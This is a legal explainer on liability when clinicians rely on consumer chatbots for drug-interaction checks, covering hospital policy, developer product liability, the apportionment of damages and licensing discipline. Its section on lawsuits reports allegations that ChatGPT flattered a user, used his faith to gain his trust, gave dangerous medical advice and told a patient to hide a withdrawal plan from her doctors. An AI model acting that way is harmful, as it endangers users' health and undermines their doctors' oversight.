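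Supplying a chatbot does not protect a hospital that leaves staff to decide what to use it for. A secure version of ChatGPT could have given the same wrong answer about verapamil, and the hospital would then have had to defend choosing it. The best policy for most hospitals is probably to supply a secure chatbot and list the tasks staff may use it for, with the check each one requires. A ban makes more sense for a small hospital that cannot yet test a chatbot, if it gives doctors a drug database that is just as quick to use.

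### How a policy becomes evidence

When the hospital is the defendant, its policies are also evidence of the standard of care but do not set it. In *Darling*, the court let the jury consider state licensing regulations, national accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what was feasible and what the hospital should have known. A patient could use a hospital's AI policy in the same way.

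The most damaging policy for a hospital is one that it does not follow. *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (Kansas Health Institute, 2026) shows how easily this could happen. Hospitals complete it by ticking boxes, including one for reviewing every six months whether AI-assisted care has worse results for some groups. A hospital that ticks this box and never holds the review gives the patient's lawyer written evidence that it broke its own rules. Having no policy is not safer, because the patient can then argue that a careful hospital would have had one.

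Monitoring also creates evidence. UCI Health announced a warning page for staff who open certain AI websites on its systems. If they click "Continue", the system logs their username and the web address. The log could show that a doctor saw the warning just before asking about a drug, or that hundreds of staff clicked through every week and managers did nothing.

To use a ban as proof that the doctor had been warned, the patient's lawyer must show that the doctor knew about it. KHI's template would make this easier because it includes a form on which staff acknowledge that they have read the rules and that violations may lead to dismissal.

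If the hospital approved the chatbot for interaction checks and did not require a second source, the doctor could cite the policy in defence. The patient might then have a better claim against the hospital for approving an unsafe method.

Fear of admitting fault should not stop a hospital from improving its policy after an injury. Under the federal rules of evidence and similar state rules, a patient generally cannot use a safety measure adopted after the injury to prove that the hospital was negligent. The old policy remains admissible, so the hospital should keep dated copies.

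### What the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a membership body of health systems, patient groups and technology companies. In September 2025, they published joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

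The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor tools more often when they are closer to decisions about patients, and repeat checks when the developer changes the model. It also recommends treating an unsafe AI recommendation like any other patient safety event, even if nobody was hurt. Hospitals can report details of the event, without patients' names, to a federally listed patient safety organisation. Federal law protects much of the material prepared for these reports from use in lawsuits, but not the medical record itself.

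CHAI (2026) published more detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026, with baseline controls in eight areas. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification's standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The certification assesses the hospital and does not validate any AI product. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced that the New Jersey network was the first to earn it.

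A certified hospital could offer its certificate as evidence that it takes oversight seriously, but the certificate would not show that a particular chatbot was safe for checking interactions. Lacking a voluntary certificate does not show negligence either. The 2025 guidance is mostly about tools that hospitals buy or build, so it is less helpful on private accounts. AMA's *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs* fills part of that gap by recommending that every policy state the permitted uses of both approved and publicly available tools.

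### What NHS Resolution covers and asks trusts to record

Under its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, NHS Resolution's cover still applies when staff use AI in ways their trust has not approved, such as through a private account, as long as they use it to diagnose, treat or care for NHS patients in the course of their employment. If the Paxlovid doctor worked for an NHS trust, the patient's compensation would not depend on whether the trust had allowed ChatGPT.

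The one exception is that the schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges when a member of staff wilfully departs from the trust's processes and this amounts to actual or alleged gross negligence. The most serious charge would be gross negligence manslaughter, which requires conduct far worse than ordinary carelessness and a death, so it could not arise for the Paxlovid patient, who survived. Even if the patient had died, the exception would apply only to the cost of the doctor's criminal defence, not to the family's claim for damages.

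Cover also applies to pilot projects and research in which the trust diagnoses, treats or cares for NHS patients. It applies to private patients when the income goes to the trust, but not when it goes to the clinician.

NHS Resolution tells trusts to keep a log of AI contracts and permitted uses, and a record of when each tool and version was in use. They should also keep the literature the tool refers to, training records, data protection assessments and any patient consent they needed. For tools whose performance may drift, the trust should record what it measures, what result would trigger action, and who can change that threshold. Clinicians should document why they followed or overrode a recommendation.

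These records could be decisive if the trust has to show, years later, that it chose and monitored a tool carefully. A trust cannot keep most of them for a chatbot on a doctor's phone, so it would have cover for the claim but little evidence to defend it. This gives trusts a practical reason to have doctors disclose such use.

NHS Resolution also advises trusts to require suppliers to hold adequate indemnity cover, and to agree with them in advance how the trust would recover its losses. A trust that accepts the supplier's risk in the contract may have to pay for the resulting losses itself.

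### What a workable policy contains

Some hospital rules are too general to change what a doctor does. Reid Health's *Use of Generative AI and Machine Learning Applications Policy* bars AI where its decision could harm a patient "unless confirmed by qualified Reid Health staff". The Paxlovid doctor was presumably qualified staff, and could claim to have confirmed the answer by reading it. A workable policy should contain at least the following:

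1. **Scope.** It covers employees, contractors, students and doctors with privileges, on hospital computers and personal phones.
2. **Tools and tasks.** It names each approved product and what staff may use it for. Approval for one task does not extend to another.
3. **The required check.** It names the source for each clinical task. For prescribing, the rule could be: "Look up every interaction in the hospital's drug database before signing. A chatbot's answer does not replace this."
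4. **Privacy.** It gives examples of what staff may not type, and says which accounts have a business associate agreement covering the hospital.
5. **A usable alternative.** Staff can open the approved tool as quickly as a consumer chatbot, and someone answers requests for new tools within a stated time.
6. **Training.** Staff practise on wrong answers, including reassuring ones, before they use the tool for patients.
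7. **Notes.** If an answer affects a decision, the doctor records the question, the answer and the check actually made.
8. **Reporting.** Staff know whom to tell about an error or a privacy breach. They can report a near miss without automatic punishment.
9. **Sanctions.** These depend on the conduct, from retraining for a first minor breach to dismissal for deliberate or repeated ones.
10. **Upkeep.** A named person keeps the records of versions, tests and contracts, and removes any promise that the hospital is not keeping.

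KHI's template is a useful starting point for several of these. It divides tasks into three risk levels and allows high-risk ones, such as decision support that affects treatment, only on tools with the strongest security. It also requires staff to stop and reclassify a tool when its use expands into clinical decisions. Its sample wording for medical records is less useful because it has the doctor state that the decision was made "independently" after a "full clinical assessment", which would be false if the doctor had simply accepted the chatbot's answer.

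Under the ten-point policy, the Paxlovid doctor could have asked the approved chatbot about verapamil but would have had to use the drug database before signing. The database should have shown the interaction. Because a busy doctor may skip even a clear instruction, the hospital should also set the prescribing software to run the same check automatically and require a reason for overriding a serious warning.

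If the doctor had ignored the instruction and overridden the warning, the hospital would still be vicariously liable to the patient, but the patient would struggle to prove that the hospital itself had been careless. The hospital would also have good grounds to discipline the doctor. If the doctor had followed the policy and the database had been wrong, disciplining the doctor would make no sense. The hospital would need to report the error, warn other prescribers and ask the supplier to correct it.

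## Decide what the developer owes and divide the damages

The Paxlovid patient may also want to sue the company that made the chatbot. The doctor and the hospital also have a reason to bring the company into the case, because any fault a court assigns to it may reduce what they pay. The claim can rest on negligence or product liability, which makes a manufacturer or seller liable for harm from a defective product. Product liability is often strict, meaning the patient does not have to prove carelessness. Suppose the chatbot was ChatGPT, so the developer is OpenAI.

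### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts developed product liability for physical goods and have usually refused to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also count as a product.

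A chatbot that answers questions about drug interactions resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died. Etkin and Joralemon report that in May 2025 a federal court allowed her design defect claims to proceed, reasoning that a chatbot can be a product despite the company's terms of service. But the judge limited the claims to defects in the app and excluded the ideas or expressions within it. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal.

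OpenAI would argue that a wrong answer about verapamil is an idea or expression. The patient would do better to criticise how the software produces answers, for example by alleging that it responds to questions about drug interactions without checking the drug's label.

A patient can also win a negligence claim without settling whether product liability applies. In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court would not extend product liability to those features. The plaintiffs had to prove carelessness to win on negligence.

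### Whether it was defective

In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California also lets a patient prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. One wrong answer would rarely be enough under either test, because no system that answers questions on any subject is always right. The Paxlovid patient would need evidence that the model often missed this interaction and that OpenAI could have prevented the mistake.

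OpenAI's clinician edition could supply part of that evidence, since the tools added for clinicians raised the same model's score on the company's benchmark. If the edition existed when the doctor asked the question, the patient could argue that OpenAI had a safer design and left it out of the consumer product. An expert would still have to compare the two products on drug interactions. OpenAI could reply that any US doctor could have used the edition for free, but that would hurt the doctor's case more than the patient's.

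A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. Doctors already know that ChatGPT can make mistakes, so a notice to that effect gives them no new information. The developer could warn more specifically that the model sometimes misses dangerous drug interactions. But a patient who sues over the lack of that warning would have to show that the doctor would have read it and looked up the drugs.

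### Whether the doctor's judgment broke the chain of causation

Another person's later carelessness does not usually free the original wrongdoer from liability if it was foreseeable. OpenAI could argue that the injury came from the prescription, which a qualified professional chose to sign. But OpenAI tells clinicians to verify information, so it would struggle to argue that a doctor's failure to do so was unforeseeable.

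Under English law, a developer's liability also depends on what it could have foreseen. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for deliberate misuse of its AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. A doctor who trusts a wrong answer is careless but is not deliberately misusing the tool. The taskforce also considers a system's autonomy relevant to the developer's liability, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. A chatbot that answers a question leaves the decision to the doctor, so OpenAI has a better argument against liability than if its software had ordered the drug itself.

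The developer has the strongest defense if the doctor read the label's warning and prescribed Paxlovid anyway. By then the doctor knew what the chatbot had missed, so the wrong answer may have had no effect on the decision.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred developers and users of AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault.

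### The learned intermediary doctrine

A drug company cannot talk to every patient, so under the learned intermediary doctrine, US courts generally let it meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. If Paxlovid's label warns doctors about verapamil and a doctor ignores the warning, the patient's claim is normally against the doctor.

Etkin and Joralemon think it may also protect an AI developer whose software assists a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in hospital records. When a chatbot advises patients directly, no clinician stands between them and the company, so the reason for the protection disappears. The Paxlovid doctor used a consumer product but still reviewed the answer and decided what to prescribe, so OpenAI would argue that the case should be treated like one involving hospital software.

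The patient can reply that courts designed the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs and medical devices, whereas OpenAI offers ChatGPT to everyone and disclaims any medical purpose. It would be odd for the company to deny that it makes a medical product and then claim a medical manufacturer's protection. The doctrine also concerns warnings, so it is no defense to a claim that the design was defective. And it protects a company only if the company warned the doctor adequately.

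Some scholars doubt that a doctor can act as an intermediary for software whose reasoning nobody can inspect. *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a vaccine case, offers a partial comparison. A nurse at a public clinic gave polio vaccine to a baby whom no doctor had assessed, and the baby developed polio. The manufacturer knew that clinics used its vaccine this way, so the court held that it should have made sure the warning reached the family. A patient could argue that a doctor who merely passes on a chatbot's answer provides no more protection than that clinic did. But the comparison is weak for the Paxlovid doctor, who could have checked the answer against the drug label without understanding the model.

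The doctrine protects manufacturers less in Canada. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a woman's breast implant ruptured after the maker failed to warn surgeons adequately. The Supreme Court of Canada held that she did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed on a proper warning. A Canadian Paxlovid patient could cite *Hollis* if OpenAI argued that this doctor would have ignored any warning.

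### What the developer's terms disclaim

Consumer terms leave very little for a customer to recover. OpenAI's 2025 terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's set the cap at $100 or six months' payments, and Google's at $200 or 12 months' payments. Google also told users not to rely on its services for medical advice. Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified professional to review certain healthcare output before anyone acted on it, a condition a doctor could claim to meet. These companies revise their terms often, so a lawyer needs the version in force on the day of the chat.

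These caps should not bind the Paxlovid patient, who did not agree to them when the doctor opened an account. Even if the patient had a ChatGPT account, the claim would arise from the doctor's use of the service. In England, a company also cannot use contract terms or notices to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

The doctor did accept the terms. If the doctor paid the patient and then brought a contribution claim against OpenAI, meaning a claim for another liable party's share of the damages, the company could cite the cap in its terms and offer $100. Whether the cap applied would depend on its wording and on state law.

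An indemnity clause in OpenAI's 2025 terms required businesses and organisations to cover the company's losses from third-party claims over their use of the service. A doctor who owned a practice might therefore win a contribution from OpenAI and then face a demand to pay it back. The clause did not apply to individuals, which should help an employed doctor with a personal account.

A hospital that buys a chatbot can negotiate over liability, but the developer may not concede much. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has complained that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. Developers' indemnities for business customers mainly cover copyright and similar claims, so a hospital should not assume that one covers a claim by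 an injured patient.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Several patients and families have sued OpenAI over medical advice that ChatGPT gave them directly. The most detailed allegations come from Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida who sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026.

According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the legal group Tech Justice Law filed for Winters, he began using GPT-4o in June 2024. At first he asked general questions, and when he asked about numbness in his thigh that October, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer. It also alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. ChatGPT allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and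 not to consider his dizzy spells serious until he had 8 to 10 more.

On 13 July 2025 Winters mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". Hours later he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. The complaint alleges that his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice in first case* reports instead that they said immobility had probably worsened his condition, which would be a weaker basis for causation.

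Winters blames ChatGPT's design as well as its individual answers. He alleges that it flattered him, used his religious faith to gain his trust and remembered personal details to keep him talking. He proposes a safer design that would automatically end a conversation in a medical crisis, as he says OpenAI's software already did for some copyright requests. The only warning he identifies on the product was that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information.

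Winters also alleges that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. Under California's evidence code, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence, which the defendant must then rebut. One of the laws he cites bans AI from implying that its advice comes from a licensed professional. OpenAI can object that this law took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after his injury. The complaint also relies on statutes for claims on behalf of people who have died, although Winters survived.

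*AI in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists eight claims in total. Besides damages, Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse requests for diagnosis and treatment, and to pause the consumer product ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

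### The other medical advice suits

Winters's case is probably not the first to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice, although The Next Web describes it as the first known suit to do so. A family had already sued in May 2026 over the overdose death of Sam Nelson, a student. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family alleges ChatGPT recommended doses and encouraged increasingly dangerous combinations of drugs. Like Winters, the family claims defective design, failure to warn and unlicensed practice.

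A later suit concerns a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who took lamotrigine for epilepsy and feared that it was affecting her speech. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to go from 400 mg to nothing in 25 days, told her to hide the plan from her doctors and encouraged her to continue after she had seizures. She died in February 2026. *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), a Hebrew news report by Guetta (2026), gives OpenAI's response that she had used a version no longer available and that the company has since improved ChatGPT's handling of sensitive and urgent situations. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents filed in a California state court. Another suit, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT broke California law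 by advising a man on mental health treatment.

OpenAI's point about newer versions may help it less in California than elsewhere. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that jurors in strict liability cases may hear about safety improvements that a manufacturer made after the injury.

Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the state courts have coordinated many of the California suits before one judge in San Francisco, as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters's suit has joined them. Most of the others allege suicide or other self-harm. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more. The reported rulings are procedural, and none decides whether ChatGPT is a product. In April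 2026, for example, a federal judge let one death claim proceed alongside a related state case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### What these suits could decide about clinicians

The Paxlovid patient could benefit from a ruling that ChatGPT is a product under California law, or that answering medical questions without looking up a source is a defective design. Only an appeals court's ruling would bind other California courts, and courts in other states could disagree. OpenAI's internal documents, if they became public, might help the patient more, since they could show what the company knew about wrong medical answers.

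Courts cannot use these suits to decide how a doctor's judgment affects the developer's liability, because no doctor mediated between ChatGPT and these users. They will therefore have no reason to apply the learned intermediary doctrine or to divide fault between OpenAI and a prescriber. The theory of unlicensed practice also fits poorly when a licensed clinician asks the question and makes the final decision.

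Much of the evidence also concerns different uses of chatbots. Winters complains of flattery and emotional dependence over months, while the Paxlovid doctor may have asked one question and received one wrong answer. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised Oxford study in which more than 1,200 people used chatbots to work through clinical scenarios. They chose the right course of action less than half the time. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full details, the chatbots identified the condition in 94 per cent of cases. The models tested are now old, but the study suggests that much of the error came from details that people left out or the chatbots failed to ask for. A doctor should know which details to include, so such findings do not show that a product is equally dangerous when a doctor uses it.

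### General-purpose developers in English law

In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind. Slaughter and May think it probably applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, so it could cover a faulty infusion pump that contains AI, but probably not a website that answers questions. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* is more definite, reporting that software has been held to fall outside the Act.

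The Paxlovid patient would therefore have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement is fairly favourable to companies that build general models. In Whittaker's summary, they will not usually be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, while the developer of a narrowly targeted application probably will be. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that an application developer may owe a duty if it knows people will use its AI in a specific context.

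OpenAI is on both sides of that distinction because it builds a general model but also sells products for healthcare. It has also reported how quickly clinicians' use is growing. It would struggle to call a doctor's question about two drugs unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that the doctor chose a consumer product nobody had tested for the task. A doctor who used a clinician edition would have a better claim that OpenAI had accepted responsibility for that use. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports the taskforce's view that an application developer's software updates could also support a duty.

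Mishcon de Reya explains that the taskforce would also allow claims where several parties' carelessness contributed to one injury but no one party's carelessness was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The Paxlovid patient may not need this rule. If a correct answer would have led the doctor to choose another treatment, both the wrong answer and the failure to check it were necessary to the injury.

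### The Medical Protection Society's case for reform

The Medical Protection Society, which has more than 300,000 members in healthcare, argues in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that English law may turn doctors into "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for defects they did not create and may not understand.

One of the society's invented cases involves a 69-year-old woman on warfarin, a blood thinner. An AI system recommends a higher dose after she has had diarrhoea and vomiting, her GP follows the recommendation, and she ends up in intensive care with a serious bleed. In another case, AI clears a chest X-ray and a reassured radiologist misses lung cancer. The society accepts that the clinicians share responsibility but says the developers should be liable too. It wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, which it believes would lead to safer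 tools and more confident use of them.

The society has a financial interest, since it helps members with negligence claims and would benefit if developers paid part of the damages. It also overstates the gap when it warns that doctors could be "wholly liable", because a doctor can already seek a contribution from a negligent developer. But proving that an AI company was negligent would be expensive, and a developer that was not negligent owes nothing. The society is right that strict liability would remove much of that difficulty.

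Reform would mainly let the Paxlovid doctor share the damages with the developer. The patient would still have a claim against the doctor, because a defective chatbot does not excuse a failure to look up two drugs. The case for reform is also weaker for general chatbots than for the society's examples. A court can say how safe a warfarin system should be because it has a single purpose, but that is much harder for a product with many uses.

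Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors* reports that the government said it would review the recommendations. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the 1987 Act, which its terms of reference, *Product Liability* (2025), call "no longer fit for purpose". In October 2026 it provisionally proposed counting software and AI systems as products, however suppliers deliver them. Under its proposals, courts could presume a defect when the evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, and the supplier could try to rebut the presumption. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* project page. Parliament would then have to act, so English patients will rely on negligence for some time yet.

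### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including standalone AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Medical Protection lists the main changes:

- Courts can consider how a product learns or changes after sale when deciding whether it is defective.
- Companies can be liable for unsafe updates.
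- A court can presume a defect or causation if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving it and has shown that it is likely.
- Companies cannot use contracts to limit their liability to the injured person.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the patient also does not shrink because someone else's act, such as a doctor's misjudgment, contributed to the harm. If a defective chatbot and a careless German doctor together injured the Paxlovid patient, the patient could recover full damages from the developer, which could then seek a contribution from the doctor.

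The patient would still have to prove that the product was defective, and OpenAI might argue that the complaint is about information rather than a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive also does not treat information as a product. The patient can reply that software generated the bad advice and that software is now a product. That seems the better reading, but the court has not ruled on it.

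A model released before the deadline stays under the old rules, but a later model, or an update that substantially changes an older one, can come under the new ones. The patient's lawyer will need to know which version the doctor used and when the company released it.

The United Kingdom does not have to adopt the directive, but Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 under the post-Brexit trading arrangements. Patients in Northern Ireland could then have a strict liability claim that patients in England lack.

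### Bills in the US Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would move American law on developer liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails.

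The RISE Act would matter more to the Paxlovid patient, because it deals with professionals who rely on AI and could leave the doctor and hospital to pay for a developer's mistake. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Dividing $1 million

Suppose the patient's damages are $1 million and a jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the doctor, 30 per cent to the hospital and 20 per cent to OpenAI. These percentages are invented, and the developer's share could easily be zero. Suppose also that the doctor is an independent contractor, so the hospital is liable only for its own failings.

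Some states use several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. Others use joint and several liability, which lets the patient collect the whole amount from any defendant, who can then claim contributions from the rest. The difference matters most when the patient cannot collect from the developer, perhaps because it is bankrupt, has no assets within the court's power or has a complete legal defence.

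| Rule | Developer | Patient collects | Doctor bears | Hospital bears | Developer bears | Patient's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | Pays | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Each pays its own share | Cannot be reached | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Any one can owe the whole | Pays | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
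| Any one can owe the whole | Cannot be reached | $1,000,000 | $625,000 | $375,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, the doctor and hospital split the missing $200,000 in proportion to their fault, five parts to three. Some courts instead leave the shortfall with whoever paid. If the hospital had paid the full $1 million and recovered $500,000 from the doctor, it would bear the other $500,000.

If the doctor is an employee, vicarious liability makes the hospital owe the patient the doctor's $500,000 as well as its own $300,000. The patient can collect that $800,000 from the hospital where each party pays only its own share, or the full $1 million where any one party can be held liable for all the damages. The hospital may have a legal right to recover the doctor's share from the doctor, though employers seldom use it.

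Many states mix the two rules. In California, any defendant can be made to pay all of the patient's financial losses, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the $1 million consisted of $600,000 in financial losses and $400,000 for pain and suffering, and OpenAI could not be reached, the patient would collect $920,000 ($600,000 + 80 per cent of $400,000). In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole only if its share exceeds 50 per cent. The doctor's share is exactly 50 per cent, so a doctor working as a contractor would owe only $500,000.

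English courts let the patient recover the whole loss from any party liable for the same injury. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, that party can claim a just and equitable share only from others who were also liable to the patient. If OpenAI was not negligent and its chatbot does not count as a product, OpenAI owes no contribution, however bad the chatbot's answer was, and an NHS trust that employed the doctor would pay all the damages.

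The doctor's lawyer has a strong reason to blame the developer where each party pays only its own share of the damages. In many states, jurors can assign fault to a company that isn't a party to the suit. A patient who doesn't sue OpenAI could fail to recover $200,000 because the doctor persuaded the jury that ChatGPT was partly to blame. The patient's lawyer should decide early whether to sue OpenAI or argue that the fault lies entirely with the doctor and hospital.

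Settling with the developer can also reduce what the patient recovers. Suppose OpenAI pays $50,000 to leave the case, and the jury later reaches the same percentages. In some states with joint and several liability, the court subtracts the $50,000, so the doctor and hospital owe $950,000 and the patient still receives $1 million. In others, it subtracts OpenAI's full 20 per cent share, so the doctor and hospital owe $800,000 and the patient receives only $850,000. Accepting $50,000 in those states makes sense only if the claim against OpenAI is weak.

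## Assess the risk to the clinician's licence

Besides suing, the Paxlovid patient can complain to the doctor's licensing board, and so can the hospital or a colleague. American insurers must also report to the state board malpractice payments made for a named doctor, so settling the patient's claim can start a second case, before the board.

### How a board case differs from a lawsuit

A board can act without an injury, so most of the argument about causation is unnecessary. Its standards also cover conduct that harms nobody physically, such as poor records, dishonesty and breaches of confidentiality. The GMC's *Extracts from Good medical practice* includes duties to be competent, recognise the limits of that competence and follow the law. Much discipline still concerns ordinary care. When the Texas Medical Board (2026) disciplined 19 doctors at its March meeting, nine of the orders related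 to the standard of care and two to unprofessional conduct.

A board case can be harder to prove than a negligence claim. The English High Court held in *Calhaem v General Medical Council* (2007) that mere negligence is not misconduct, and that one negligent act is less likely to amount to misconduct than several. California's statute lists gross negligence and repeated negligent acts as grounds for discipline, but not a single act of ordinary negligence. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Health Practitioners Disciplinary Tribunal decisions* describes a doctor who reacted by reflex to a painful bite. The tribunal found negligence but no professional misconduct, and imposed no sanction.

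A British tribunal also asks whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired now. In *General Medical Council & Anor v Dr Andre J Grajn* (The National Archives), the tribunal looked for "evidence of insight, remediation and the likelihood of repetition". A doctor who has admitted a mistake and changed how they check drugs may therefore keep an unrestricted licence, although neither step would defeat the patient's claim for damages.

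Sanctions range from a warning to loss of the licence. Only the most serious complaints reach a tribunal. According to the General Medical Council, 124 of the 160 tribunals held in 2025 found a doctor's fitness to practise impaired. They struck off 48 doctors, suspended 68 and put conditions on the licences of seven.

### The federation's 2024 guidance

In the United States, the main reference on AI for medical boards is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), published by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). The FSMB supports the boards but does not license or discipline anyone. States can adopt, change or ignore its guidance.

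The Federation of State Medical Boards considers the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any resulting harm. It wants boards to scrutinise a tool more closely the nearer its function comes to practising medicine. A tool that schedules appointments needs little scrutiny, while one that recommends a treatment needs much more.

A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. Failing to apply human judgment to an output also violates the doctor's professional duties. A doctor who doesn't follow the recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it. If nobody can trace how the software reached its answer, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of the answer and explain why acting on it met the standard of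 care.

Parts of the FSMB's guidance are too broad for chatbots. It wants doctors to document how they used any result, which read literally would include the answer to a spelling question. It also thinks doctors should generally reject a recommendation only if following it would breach the standard of care. But a doctor might pass over a suitable antiviral that a chatbot suggested because the patient prefers an equally suitable one. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is more practical, since it asks doctors to record AI use when it influences a decision.

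FSMB also goes further than the common law on what doctors should tell patients. It wants doctors to obtain consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care and to disclose when and how they use AI. A board that adopted this guidance could treat failure to disclose chatbot use as a fault in itself.

Medical boards were already disciplining clinicians for inadequate records before chatbots could draft notes. According to FSMB, such records were the basis for 6 per cent of all board disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

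### The American Medical Association's objection

Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected to the guidance within weeks. He complained that it creates a new duty and makes the physician "solely liable" for harm from AI, according to *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024). The association favours shared liability, with responsibility falling on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Glenn Cohen, the Harvard law professor who helped devise the framework for predicting AI liability, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He thought hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly should bear some of the liability, and he also pointed to developers.

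FSMB did not respond to Payne's requests for comment, but its guidance contains much of a reply. The guidance does not make the physician solely liable. Boards have authority over licensees, not tools, and when they discipline a doctor they do not decide how a court should divide damages. FSMB also expects hospitals that choose AI tools to train doctors, show them performance reports and review the tools regularly. It wants developers to help doctors know when and how to use their products, and to design those products so that boards can audit them.

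The objection still has some force. A patient's lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence of the standard of care, and a board cannot discipline the developer or, usually, the hospital. If a hospital required a doctor to use a poorly tested system, the doctor could face a board while the people who chose it did not. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* handles this better. It holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI, and expects developers, employers and any doctors who created, tested or updated the technology to answer for that work.

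None of this helps the Paxlovid doctor much. Nobody made the doctor use a consumer chatbot, and the doctor could most easily have prevented the harm, by looking up the two drugs.

### The 2026 workgroup and the letter to the federation

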